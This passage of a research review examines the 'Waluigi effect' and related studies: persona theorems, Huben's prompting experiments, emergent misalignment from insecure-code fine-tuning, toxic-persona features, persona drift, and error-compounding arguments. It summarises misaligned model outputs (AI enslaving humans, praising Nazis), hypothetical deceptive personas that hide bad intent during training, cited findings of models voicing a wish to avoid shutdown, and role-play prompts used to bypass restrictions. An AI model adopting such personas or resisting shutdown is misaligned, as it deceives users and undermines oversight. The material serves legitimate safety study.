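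The waiting time also depends heavily on the length of the window and how often the Waluigi outputs a B. With a window of twenty outputs, the average wait for a flip rises from 2,050 steps to more than two million. But a Waluigi who hides better is harder to rule out. If he outputs a B only once in a thousand times, and the window holds a thousand outputs, his probability never falls below about 27%, and the average wait is roughly 3,700 steps. In reply to the original example, Nardo similarly suggested that training would already have removed any Waluigi who revealed himself half the time, and that the remaining ones would be deceptive, each triggered by a different phrase.

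Even so, Nardo conceded in the comments that the original argument had been "sloppy" and that flips are not inevitable. A model can also get stuck in other ways, such as repeating the same word endlessly, which Nardo calls mode collapse. Nardo's *Remarks 1–18 on GPT (compressed)* (2023), published later the same month, adds that Waluigis are not the most likely of these traps. It also presents a more formal example in which the text always ends up entirely unfriendly, but Nardo again defines Waluigi as a character who stays unfriendly for as long as an unfriendly token remains in the context window. In a real model, no such state is strictly permanent, because every token has a probability above zero.

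### What RLHF can strengthen

Nardo thinks RLHF makes matters worse mainly because a deceptive Waluigi gives the answers that people rate highly, so the training doesn't remove him. An example from the comments adds a third Mario character, Bowser, who is openly bad. Luigi, the deceptive Waluigi and Bowser each start with a probability of one third, and RLHF eliminates Bowser. Luigi's and Waluigi's probabilities both rise to one half, so the combined probability of the two bad characters falls from two thirds to one half.

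RLHF could favour Waluigi over Luigi only if the two behaved differently during training and Waluigi earned better ratings. One commenter compared Waluigi to a character who acts like Luigi but is waiting to defect and rant about toaster ovens. This character would also get good ratings, but nobody worries that RLHF promotes him, because he never rants during training and so the ranting has no effect on it. If a Waluigi does slip during training, he gets a bad rating, which makes that behaviour less likely. Another commenter concluded that RLHF counts against all Waluigis, though less against those who rarely slip.

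The language of selection can also mislead, because RLHF adjusts a single network, not a population of characters who watch what happens to one another. Nardo imagined a thousand such characters, who see the badly behaved ones killed off and learn to deceive in order to survive.

One commenter suggested a more concrete way in which RLHF could strengthen the opposite behaviour. Suppose that some quantity X inside the network is always positive during training, and that part of the network produces good behaviour when X is positive but would produce the reverse if X were negative. RLHF strengthens that part because of the good behaviour, so a prompt that made X negative would bring out the opposite more strongly than before RLHF. The commenter had found that the right prompt could reverse the usual sign of some neurons in a small GPT-2 model, but had not found a complete mechanism of this kind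 in a model trained with RLHF. Researchers could still test this version of the Waluigi effect by intervening on X.

Nardo also cited experiments in which models trained with more RLHF more often expressed a wish not to be shut down. Another commenter replied that most of those tests asked for a one-word answer, which is very different from a change of character in a long conversation. The commenter added that the same training had made the models' answers more agreeable and less narcissistic.

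### A theorem about competing personas

A later mathematical version of the effect comes from Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*. They treat a model as a combination of personas, each with a weight β, and the weights add up to one. Nardo's picture averages the characters' predictions, but Lee and colleagues multiply them:

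P(o) = (1/Z) × P₁(o)^β₁ × P₂(o)^β₂ × …

where o is a possible output and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The difference matters. Suppose there are only two possible outputs, A and B, and two personas with equal weight, one of which gives B a probability of 1% and the other 50%. Averaging gives B a probability of 25.5%, while multiplying gives it 9.1%. In a product, one persona can come close to vetoing an output, so the theorem applies to a different kind of model from the one Nardo described.

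Each persona has a profile, which is positive for outputs it favours and negative for outputs it disfavours:

vᵢ(o) = log Pᵢ(o) − (average of log Pᵢ over the model's outputs)

To compare two personas, Lee and colleagues multiply their profiles output by output and average the results:

⟨vᵢ, vⱼ⟩ = Σ_o P(o) × vᵢ(o) × vⱼ(o)

If this number is negative, the personas pull in opposite directions. The strength of a persona's profile is ‖v‖ = √⟨v, v⟩.

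Now raise Luigi's weight by δ, and require that the model's overall behaviour shift by no more than ε. (The shift is the change in the log-probabilities of outputs, measured in the same way as the strength of a profile.) Suppose that Waluigi is the only persona opposed to Luigi, and that no persona on Luigi's side loses weight. Leaving out a small error term, the theorem states that

increase in Waluigi's weight ≥ (δ‖v_L‖² − ε‖v_L‖) / |⟨v_W, v_L⟩|

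where L stands for Luigi and W for Waluigi. The reasoning is short. Raising Luigi's weight pushes the model's behaviour towards Luigi by δ‖v_L‖. If the behaviour may shift by only ε, which is less than that, something has to push the other way, and only Waluigi can.

Suppose Luigi has strength 1, Waluigi is his exact mirror image, and Luigi's weight rises by 0.10. If overall behaviour can shift by at most 0.02, Waluigi's weight must rise by at least 0.08. If behaviour can shift by 0.10 or more, the formula gives zero or a negative number, so Waluigi's weight needn't rise.

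Everything therefore depends on the assumption that behaviour barely changes while the good persona's weight goes up. There are several ways to raise Luigi's weight, and they have very different effects:

| Change in weights | Shift in behaviour towards Luigi |
|---|---|
| Luigi +0.10, Waluigi +0.10, a neutral persona −0.20 | 0 |
| Luigi +0.10, a near-copy of Luigi −0.10 | about 0 |
| Luigi +0.10, a neutral persona −0.10 | 0.10 |
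| Luigi +0.10, Waluigi −0.10 | 0.20 |

Waluigi gains only when he is there to cancel out Luigi's gain. A developer who trains a model to behave better wants its behaviour to change, and would be happiest to see Waluigi lose weight. (If Luigi and Waluigi both gain, some other persona has to lose, because the weights add up to one. Taken literally, the version of the theorem with a single Waluigi rules this out, since it doesn't let even neutral personas lose weight. The general version does allow it.)

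Lee and colleagues justify the assumption by pointing out that developers often penalise a model during fine-tuning for straying too far from its original behaviour, so that it keeps its abilities. This penalty limits the overall shift, but a developer can stay within the limit by raising Luigi's weight less. The theorem requires Luigi's weight to rise by more than the limit would allow on its own, and ordinary fine-tuning doesn't obviously force that.

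Even where the theorem applies, it doesn't establish Nardo's claim that the opposite behavior becomes easier to elicit. Luigi and Waluigi largely cancel each other out, and the model behaves much as it did before. Nardo's claim would hold only if a prompt could remove Luigi's influence while leaving Waluigi's in place, which the theorem doesn't address.

Lee and colleagues caution that "Luigi" and "Waluigi" are convenient names for parts of a probability model and needn't match any persona or circuit that researchers could identify in a network. This caution is necessary because, as they also prove, any set of output probabilities can be split into any number of personas, so the difficulty that Nardo acknowledged for averages affects products too. They propose bringing Waluigi out on purpose and then suppressing it. They prove that, for the same limit on overall change, this reduces bad outcomes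 more than strengthening Luigi alone, but the proof uses the same idealised setting.

### Which opposite?

Most characters have many possible opposites, which makes these arguments harder to follow than if each character had only one. Reversing every trait in Nardo's description of ChatGPT produces a character who is rude, conservative, racist, stupid and deceitful. People who worry about deceptive AI usually imagine a character who is deceitful but clever, and perhaps very polite. Specifying that character requires choosing which traits to reverse. Five traits allow 32 combinations, and choosing among the combinations of fifty traits could take up to fifty bits. An opposite therefore takes few bits to specify only if the simplest one, with every trait reversed, is good enough.

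For some traits, it isn't clear what a flip would mean. The opposite of a helpful assistant could be one that sabotages the user's work, refuses every request or is merely incompetent. A commenter on Nardo's post observed that the rebellious persona many users had got ChatGPT to adopt was still friendly and informative, and differed from the original mainly in having fewer restrictions.

The theorem has a similar problem, because it counts a persona as opposed to Luigi if their profiles conflict even slightly. A terse persona might qualify if Luigi is chatty. Unless we assume a single Waluigi, the extra weight could be spread over many such personas, none of them villainous.

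A chatbot's character has so many possible opposites that it is easy to find a Waluigi after the fact. If a polite and honest chatbot becomes hostile, the change can be described as a flip from polite to rude, and if it starts to flatter its users, as a flip from honest to dishonest. For a fair test, researchers have to name the opposite before training begins, then compare how much prompting it takes to bring out that behaviour before and after training.

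## The Waluigi effect: tests and later evidence on personas

Within weeks of Nardo's post, the blogger Robert Huben began testing part of the argument, namely whether a model goes on making mistakes once its prompt contains some. Huben didn't compare a model before and after training, so the experiments can't show whether training makes the opposite behaviour easier to bring out.

### False sums and blue apples

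Huben first gave GPT-4 lists of up to 1,024 false sums, each followed by an unfinished one, such as "1+3=7. 8+2=5. 5+6=". Huben tried 100 prompts at each length. As the lists grew, the number of wrong completions rose, fell and rose again, but never exceeded 38 in 100. After two false sums, eight of the 100 completions were remarks such as "This sequence does not follow" instead of numbers.

If the model were choosing between characters as Nardo described, a long list of false sums should have made it answer wrongly almost every time. Suppose that a competent character gets 1% of such sums wrong, while a character who writes nonsense gets them all wrong. Each false sum then favours the nonsense-writer by 100 to 1. Even if he started with a probability of one in a million, three false sums would make the two characters about equally likely, and a fourth would make him 99% likely. The 38% error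 rate after a thousand false sums is far too low to fit this account. But the false sums were all in the user's message. The assistant had made no mistakes, so the text was consistent with a competent assistant talking to a user who couldn't add.

The next experiment was meant to put the mistakes in the assistant's own replies. Huben published the hypotheses and analysis plan in advance, then had GPT-3.5 answer simple questions by choosing between two words, as in "Apples are (red/blue)". The final question followed between zero and ten others, all with wrong answers. Huben used ten versions of the instructions. Some told the model to answer correctly, incorrectly or consistently with its earlier answers, and one told it to choose between being a Luigi, who is always right, and a Waluigi, who is always wrong. Four others gave it an IQ of 100, 150, 200 or 1,000, because Nardo had suggested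 that exaggerated praise would backfire. In all, Huben collected 10,650 responses.

The results in *Research Report* seemed to count against Nardo's hypothesis. Unless the instructions told it to answer incorrectly, GPT-3.5 was never wrong more than 14% of the time, even after ten wrong answers. Huben suggested that good behaviour might be a stable state that a model returns to after a slip, the reverse of Nardo's attractor. But Huben also listed the low error rates as a possible sign that the study had run the model incorrectly.

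Something was. A chat model receives each message with a label showing whether it comes from the developer's instructions (the "system"), the user or the assistant. Huben's code had labelled the earlier wrong answers as system messages, so once again the assistant had made no mistakes. Huben corrected the labels and repeated the experiment, with very different results:

| Instructions | Share of wrong answers in the corrected data |
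|---|---|
| Always answer incorrectly | Above 95% almost throughout |
| Be consistent with earlier answers, or choose Luigi or Waluigi | Near zero at first, above 90% after four wrong answers |
| The other seven versions | Near zero up to two wrong answers, then a steady rise to roughly 70% after ten |

After ten wrong answers, every version had an error rate above 60%. The bug had hidden a real effect, unlike the five-token limit in Ballı's study of judges, which had created a false one.

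### How sudden was the change?

The corrected data support Nardo's premise that a model's next reply depends on how its character has behaved so far. They also fit simpler explanations, such as a general tendency to continue patterns.

The results count against Nardo's claim that "a single line of dialogue" is enough to trigger a collapse. With most instructions, one wrong answer made no significant difference, and the error rate passed 10% only after at least three wrong answers. It rose quickly when the instructions asked for consistency or offered a choice between Luigi and Waluigi, but those instructions had already introduced the idea of an all-or-nothing character.

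For the other seven versions, the error rate rose from around 10% after three wrong answers to around 70% after ten. The odds of a mistake therefore grew about 21-fold over seven answers, or roughly 1.5-fold per answer. A Luigi who slips 1% of the time would have lost ground to an always-wrong Waluigi by 100 to 1 with each mistake. (An average can conceal sudden flips, however. Huben took only one answer from each set of questions, so a 70% error rate could mean that every set gave a 70% chance of a mistake, or that 70% of the sets had tipped the model over completely.)

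Praise made no significant difference to the effect of earlier mistakes. The highest IQ Huben tested was well short of the 9,000 that Nardo gave Jane, but there was no sign of a difference emerging as the IQ rose.

Neither experiment tested whether flips are inevitable or permanent. Huben wrote all the earlier answers, and the model supplied only the last one. Huben hoped to simulate full conversations later, with the model's own answers fed back into the prompt. One or two mistakes barely raised the error rate, so a model might rarely start a run of mistakes on its own. A test of whether flips are permanent would also need prompts with some correct answers after the wrong ones. Wrong factual answers, such as calling apples blue, are also very different from turning on the user.

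### Insecure code and hostile answers

A much more dramatic change of character, this one caused by training, became public in February 2025. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and didn't mention it. As expected, the model learned to write insecure code, and did so more than 80% of the time.

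It also gave hostile answers to questions unrelated to code. It said that AI should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology and recommended crimes. On selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning harmful or hostile in ways its developer didn't intend, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. For the later GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50%. Betley and colleagues call this behavior emergent misalignment.

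For comparison, the researchers trained one model on secure code, another to comply with harmful requests, and a third on the same insecure code but with user messages changed to ask for it, for example for teaching purposes. None of these models became hostile in a similar way. The third comparison is the most informative because the code was identical and only the apparent reason for writing it had changed.

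Nardo's argument was about training for good behaviour, so this result doesn't test it directly, although a helpful assistant that starts wanting to rule people does resemble a Waluigi. The nearest equivalent here is the model trained on secure code. It didn't give hostile answers, but Betley and colleagues weren't trying to elicit any from it. The hostile model usually still refused openly harmful requests, so it wasn't an exact opposite of the original.

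The effect also appears in models without safety training. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a base model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, on the insecure code, and it gave misaligned answers more often than the version already trained as an assistant. They advise caution about the size of the difference, because the base model answered everything in code, and it was sometimes hard to tell a hostile answer from a merely insecure one. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, by Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), reports a similar result for a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning on bad advice made it about as misaligned as the ordinary version. When the researchers instead rewarded a reasoning model for bad answers, the version without safety training became more misaligned than the one with it. If safety training had been strengthening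 a hidden opposite, one would expect the safety-trained version to become more misaligned.

### Finding the bad characters inside the model

Wang and colleagues also looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, each of which ideally represents a recognisable idea. Theirs had 2.1 million. They compared the features before and after fine-tuning on bad advice and shortlisted the 1,000 whose activity had risen most. They then steered the model with each one:

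new activity = old activity + strength × direction of the feature

A positive strength adds the feature, and a negative one subtracts it. This left ten features with the strongest control over misalignment. Wang and colleagues call the most powerful one the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and subtracting it suppressed such answers in the fine-tuned models. In ordinary text, the feature is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. It is also active on prompts meant to get around a chatbot's restrictions by giving the chatbot another character to play.

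The study's explanation is that a base model learns to imitate many characters, including villains. Fine-tuning on bad advice then strengthens whatever makes bad advice more likely, including the imitation of villains. Villains also behave badly in other ways, so the model's answers get worse on other subjects too. Some of the reasoning models in the study mentioned a "bad boy" persona in their written reasoning.

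The steering results are good evidence for this explanation, but they suggest several bad personas rather than a single Waluigi. Several of the ten features concern sarcasm, such as satirical advice or scathing reviews. One represents sarcastic descriptions of the opposite of common sense, the closest of the ten to Nardo's idea of inversion. Each set of bad advice activated a different mixture of features, and none of the resulting models behaved quite like a model steered with a single feature.

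Wang and colleagues also reversed the change easily. After further training on about 120 examples of secure code, only one ambiguous answer on their main test still counted as misaligned. The same amount of training on correct health advice left 0.5% of answers misaligned. On a broader set of tests, some bad behaviours didn't quite return to their original level. Nardo's claim about permanent flips concerned conversations, so these results don't refute it, but they show that a bad character can be easy to remove with further training.

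In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four models with public weights. Steering a single feature could make as many as 62% of an aligned model's answers misaligned. They searched a million web documents for text that activated the features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Nardo was therefore right to think that antagonists in the training text matter, though they need not be the exact opposite of any character.

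Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes a simpler way to find such directions. For a trait such as evil or flattery,

persona vector = average activity when the model shows the trait − average activity when it doesn't

Adding the vector in two small models brought out the trait. Subtracting it after bad training suppressed the trait but made the models less capable. A better method was to add the "evil" vector during the bad training and leave it out afterwards. Because the vector already produced the trait, the training did less to build it into the model, which kept its good behaviour and nearly all of its ability.

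### Characters without opposites

The persona selection model, the 2026 account by Marks, Lindsey and Olah, brings these findings together. It predicts that training on an example will make the assistant more like the sort of character who would give the example's answer in that situation.

In a simplified version, the training examples serve as evidence, just as the text of a conversation did for Nardo. Suppose a malicious assistant starts with a probability of 1% and is twice as likely as a helpful one to slip a security flaw into someone's code. Ten such examples multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which raises the probability of a malicious assistant to about 91%. If the user asks for flawed code, a helpful assistant is just as likely as a malicious one to write it, so the probability stays at 1%. This matches what Betley and colleagues found when they changed only the user's messages.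 Marks and colleagues compare the difference to that between praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in a school play.

The account also explains some odder results. A model fine-tuned to use old names for birds also gave the number of US states as 38, as though it were the nineteenth century. When Marks and colleagues started a reply for Claude Opus 4 with a thought about hiding its secret goal, the model's continuation gave the goal as making paperclips. Making paperclips is a stock example from discussions of AI catastrophe, and it is hard to see how Claude's later training could have rewarded that answer.

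Nardo's theory and the persona selection model both draw their characters from the training text, but they have different implications:

| | Waluigi effect | Persona selection model |
|---|---|---|
| Training on good answers | Makes the opposite character easier to bring out | Makes the assistant more like someone who would give those answers |
| Character that replaces the assistant | Its opposite | Whichever one best fits the training and the prompt |
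| Return to the assistant after a bad reply | Should not happen | Nothing rules it out |

Marks and colleagues don't know how much of a chatbot's behaviour their account explains. In one test, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a message from a user who was about to flip a coin. Heads meant a task the model tends to prefer, and tails meant one it tends to avoid. The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%, while across many such messages its base model was usually close to even. The assistant's preferences had affected text in the user's voice, so training had done more than select a character for the assistant to play.

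They also raise a possibility close to Nardo's argument from fiction. A model might simulate a whole story as well as a character, and the story could be like *Breaking Bad*, in which a decent man becomes corrupt. They give no evidence that this happens.

Like Nardo's account, this one can be hard to disprove. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 said no and then yes in the same reply. Few human characters would do that, but Marks and colleagues suggest that the model was trying and failing to portray a consistent assistant. That may be true, but if every strange reply can be explained this way, such replies can't be evidence against the theory. Its successes with fine-tuning are more convincing because they involve definite predictions about the effects of changing the training examples.

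### How unified is the bad character?

If training on harmful material simply selects a malicious character, the resulting model should describe itself as malicious. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, tested this by fine-tuning Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of harmful material. They then showed each model descriptions of a well-behaved AI and a badly behaved one and asked which it resembled.

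| Training material | Chose the badly behaved AI | Questions with at least one harmful answer in ten tries |
|---|---|---|
| Risky financial, bad medical and extreme sports advice | 96–100% | 87–93% |
| Insecure code | 0% | 65% |
| Bad legal advice | 0% | 92% |
| Bad security advice | 0% | 97% |

The last column makes the models look more consistently harmful than they were. If each answer had a 20% chance of being harmful, 89% of questions would get at least one harmful answer in ten tries.

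The split in how the models described themselves is still striking, and Llama 3.1 70B showed a somewhat weaker version of it. When Weckauff and colleagues showed the insecure-code model one of its own harmful answers beside a harmless alternative, it picked its own as the more typical only 14% of the time. They call such models "inverted", but not in Nardo's sense. A deceptive Waluigi would hide his bad intentions behind good behaviour, while these models behaved badly in plain view and described themselves as good. Weckauff and colleagues suggest that the training changed the models' behaviour more than their self-description. An early look inside the models is consistent with this, since harmful behaviour and self-description corresponded to nearly unrelated directions.

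Harmful training may also damage a model's ability to play characters in general. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that misaligned models answering questionnaires in character gave more extreme ratings, and that their ratings varied more when they answered the same question again in the same role. In Qwen3-235B, the internal differences between characters also spanned fewer dimensions. What looks like a switch to a villain could therefore be partly a loss of distinctions between characters.

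### The opposite of an assistant

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured which characters are least like the assistant. They had three models play 275 roles and recorded the models' internal activity for each. The assistant axis is the direction in this activity from the average role to the default assistant. Roles such as reviewer and consultant are at the assistant's end, while bards, hermits, ghosts and leviathans are at the other. Models pushed far enough toward that other end often became mystical and theatrical.

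On this measure, the opposite of a helpful assistant is closer to a mad poet than to a villain. Angels and demons are about equally far from the assistant, although a model playing a demon gives more harmful answers. The result depends partly on how Lu and colleagues defined the axis, but a standard method for finding the direction along which the roles differ most produced a similar axis without using the assistant.

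The axis is also relevant to Nardo's claim that an opposite is easy to specify once training has located the assistant. Reversing a direction is easy, but Lu and colleagues found that the main differences between roles in Gemma were nearly the same in its base model, so assistant training wasn't needed to create them.

Bad characters were easy to bring out with prompts. Harmful requests succeeded 65% to 89% of the time when the prompt told the model to play a character likely to cooperate, but at most 4.5% of the time without a character. Lu and colleagues didn't try these prompts on base models, so their results don't show whether training made the characters easier or harder to bring out.

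### Do long conversations change the character?

Models move away from the assistant persona during conversations. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, a 2026 paper, cites an earlier finding that LLaMA-2-70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself. The paper also discusses the idea that without a human partner, a model settles into an attractor, which is whatever manner its training reinforced most. On that view, the attractor would result from the training rather than oppose it.

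Lu and colleagues simulated conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed close to the assistant persona when the user wanted help with code or writing, but drifted away from it in emotional, therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about the nature of AI. The content of the user's latest message predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that the position depends mostly on the latest message and much less on where the model was before.

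This counts somewhat against the idea of a one-way flip, since a model stuck in a Waluigi persona should stay there whatever the user says next. The evidence is indirect, because the user's messages also depend on the earlier conversation and nobody deliberately tried to bring the model back. Measuring along a single axis could also miss a character who sounds like an assistant but means harm.

Drift away from the assistant did make harm more likely, so Lu and colleagues tried to limit it. If h is the model's internal activity, v the assistant direction (with length 1) and τ the lowest permitted position along it, then

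new h = h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0)

With a lower limit of 5, a model at position 2 is pushed up by 3 and a model already above 5 is unaffected. Applying the limit at several layers cut harmful answers to the character prompts by nearly 60% without reducing the models' performance on four tests of ability.

Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, studied much longer conversations, taken from real sessions with coding agents. They copied one session of 1,242 user turns at twelve points and asked each copy unrelated questions, such as which programming language it liked best. The original session continued undisturbed. They scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how much it sounded like the usual cautious assistant, and compared it with answers given after meaningless filler of the same length:

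drift = average score after filler − average score after the real session

Of 23 models, 17 drifted by at least 0.30 points. The drift was often present at the earliest point measured and didn't build up steadily, as it might have if every reply carried a risk of a permanent flip. One short exchange that reminded the model who it was and showed the expected style of answer restored the usual manner in nearly all the models tested. Control messages suggest that much of this recovery came from a general reset and not from the reminder itself.

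These results weigh against permanent drift, but the drift was mild. For example, a model that had denied having preferences might now say it liked Python. Ding and colleagues measured how the assistant spoke and do not claim that its identity changed more deeply, so a rare lapse into hostility could behave differently.

### Which parts of the Waluigi effect survived

In this report's terms, the Waluigi effect has mostly been re-explained. Chatbots do sometimes turn hostile, but Nardo's account of the cause has held up less well than the general idea behind it. That idea, simulator theory's picture of a model as a mixture of characters, is now part of the persona selection model and has much better evidence. For emergent misalignment, the evidence includes interventions on the supposed cause, which support the view that bad examples draw a model towards bad characters.

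The claims specific to Nardo are weaker. The characters that replace an assistant vary and often aren't its opposite. The available measurements suggest that drift is usually reversible, and Nardo had already conceded that a flip isn't inevitable. There is some indirect evidence against the claim that RLHF makes matters worse, because base models and models without safety training also become misaligned, sometimes more so. But those experiments used harmful fine-tuning and didn't measure how much prompting it takes to bring out a named opposite before and after ordinary RLHF.

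The deceptive Waluigi also remains untested. Counting bad answers wouldn't reveal it, but looking inside the model might. When Wang and colleagues mixed small amounts of bad data into good, the toxic persona feature became more active at only 5% bad data, a level at which the model gave no misaligned answers on their test. Researchers could track the same feature through ordinary RLHF to see whether it becomes more active while the answers improve.

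## Claims that long outputs must fail

Huben's corrected experiments showed that a chat model gives wrong answers more often after it has already given several. In March 2023, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made the better-known and much stronger claim that errors accumulate so quickly in language models that long answers will almost always be wrong. Two years later, researchers at Apple reported that the accuracy of models trained to reason before answering collapses once a puzzle passes a certain size. Models do tend to fail more often on longer tasks, so the dispute is mainly about the cause and whether the failure is inevitable.

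### One wrong token in a hundred

LeCun put the argument on a slide headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed", where "autoregressive" means that the model generates each token from the ones before it. Suppose every token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. Then an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

If the per-token error probability e is 0.01 and errors are independent, the chance that a 500-token answer (very roughly 375 English words) is correct is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* quotes LeCun's slide as adding, "It's not fixable (without a major redesign)."

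Brando Miranda, a critic of emergent abilities, accepts the algebra in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026) but leaves open whether real systems satisfy its premises. The slide states one premise, that errors are independent. According to *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025), LeCun called this a strong assumption in a 2024 interview. The formula also assumes that the error rate stays constant and that no error can be corrected.

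Independence matters less than the other two. Even if errors depend on one another, the chance of a perfect answer is

P(correct) = (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂) … (1 − eₙ)

where each e is the chance of an error at that token when everything before it is right. The exponential decline comes from keeping these numbers constant. If the rate starts at 1% and halves every 100 tokens, the chance of a perfect answer is 14% after 500 tokens and never drops below 13%.

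Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that the rate does fall for most tokens, because they become more predictable as the text accumulates. The risk is then concentrated in a small number k of key tokens, such as factual claims and logical connectives:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_other)^(n − k)

Concentrating the risk in key tokens doesn't help by itself. If 50 of the 500 tokens each have a 10% chance of being wrong and the rest are safe, the average error rate is still 1%, and the chance of a perfect answer is 0.5%, as it was for Barak's chain of 50 steps. The model gives a more hopeful result only if key tokens become a smaller share of the text as it gets longer. Arbuzov and colleagues assume that they do, but the main measurement they cite is that about 9% of tokens in natural text depend on distant context. If that share were the same at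 every length, the chance of a perfect answer would still fall exponentially. They acknowledge that nobody has measured k and the two error rates together on one test.

### Slips that a model can repair

The assumption that errors can't be repaired is easier to challenge. LeCun's Twitter thread, copied on a Japanese page titled *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* ("Autoregressive LLMs always err"), defines e as the probability that a token "exits the tree of 'correct' answers". Read literally, this definition makes every error fatal, because an answer that the model can still correct hasn't left the tree. But e then excludes slips that the model later corrects, which makes 1% per token a very high estimate.

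Suppose a model slips on 1% of tokens and catches 95% of its slips. Only 0.05% of tokens then contain a fatal error, and

(1 − 0.0005)^500 ≈ 0.78

Catching a fixed share of errors raises the chance of a correct answer from under 1% to about 78%. But it only slows the exponential decline, and at 5,000 tokens the chance is down to 8%. This is consistent with LeCun's concession in the thread that training can reduce e, the error rate per token, but can't eliminate the problem.

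The curve changes shape if a model can recover at any later point. Let r be the chance, at each token, that a model which has gone wrong gets back on course. In a very long text,

chance of being on course = r / (e + r)

With e at 0.01 and r at 0.05, the formula gives 83%, however long the text becomes. It suits a model that works through a problem in rough notes and then gives a short answer, but not a list in which every line has to be right, because a later correction can't remove a wrong line.

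Theorists still sometimes assume that a model cannot recover from an error. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) measures the distance between a model's output and a reference answer, and assumes that adding tokens never brings the two closer. This assumption is reasonable when the text must match the reference, but it excludes cases where a model writes "that's wrong" and restarts the calculation.

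An early forum reply, *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"*, attributed the problem to the training data instead of to writing one token at a time. Books and websites contain few examples of a language model's own mistakes followed by a good correction, and according to the post, a human-written collection of them would have to be enormous. Developers later used reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers, which lets a model practise on its own output, including its mistakes, so it can learn to recover from them without human-written corrections.

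### When errors breed errors

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested whether the error rate stays constant. They gave models a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number. At every turn the model received one of the words, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge.

Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. But by turn 15, even Qwen3-32B, the best of the Qwen and Gemma models in this test, had less than a 50% chance of having made no errors. At a constant error rate of 1% per turn, the chance would not have fallen that low until turn 69, so the error rate was evidently rising.

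Sinha and colleagues considered two possible causes of the drop in accuracy, the growing length of the conversation and the mistakes in it. To separate them, they rewrote the model's earlier answers to contain a chosen share of errors and measured its accuracy at turn 100. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower than at the start, which is an effect of length. It fell further as they added errors, an effect they call self-conditioning. Length barely affected models with more than 200 billion parameters over 100 turns, but errors in the history still made them less accurate.

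Self-conditioning, in which a model's earlier mistakes make later ones more likely, contradicts the assumption in LeCun's formula that errors are independent, but it doesn't make the formula more pessimistic. It makes recovery from an error harder, and the formula already treats an answer as lost at the first error, so only the error rate before that point matters. If mistakes cluster after other mistakes, the average error rate is higher than the rate in runs that are still error-free, so using the average in the formula underestimates the chance of a perfect run.

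Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of wrong answers as after a history of correct ones. Reinforcement learning may have taught them to aim for the right answer instead of continuing the pattern. The software also removes the reasoning from earlier turns, which may also have helped by giving each new turn a fresher start. Deleting old turns also helped the models without reasoning, which supports the second explanation, though both could be true.

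In a final test, models had to add up many numbers in a single turn. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps with at least 80% accuracy, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If GPT-5's error rate was constant, it left about one error uncorrected in every 10,000 steps. Even if each step took only one token, that is a hundredth of the 1% in the example above. (Adding numbers is easier to split into independent parts than most long tasks, as the researchers point out.)

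Sinha and colleagues also turn the usual lesson of the formula around. The length at which a model succeeds half the time is

n = ln 0.5 / ln(1 − e) ≈ 0.69 / e

which gives 69 steps at an error rate of 1% and 693 at 0.1%. Halving a small error rate therefore doubles the length of task a model can manage. Nothing in the formula sets a maximum length, unless e has some lower limit that training can't get past, and LeCun's argument doesn't supply one.

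### Do AI agents have a half-life?

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI, measures how long people take to complete tasks and then gives the same tasks to AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out a series of actions. The tasks mostly involve software and AI research. An agent's 50% time horizon is how long people take to complete tasks that the agent has a 50% chance of completing.

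The philosopher Toby Ord noticed that METR's early results looked like radioactive decay. In Ord (2025), *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time, so that

chance of success = 0.5^(t/h)

where t is the length of the task and h is the agent's 50% horizon. This is LeCun's formula with minutes in place of tokens. It predicts that the horizon for 80% success is 0.32 times the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, so its 80% horizon should have been 19 minutes, and METR's estimate was 15. Ord thought the fit suggested that the tasks consisted of many subtasks, any of which could end the attempt, and that agents were poor at recovering from mistakes. He warned that the pattern might not extend to other kinds of task.

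In February 2026, Ord abandoned the constant rate. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, credits an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who added a second number, k, to the curve:

chance of success = 0.5^((t/h)^k)

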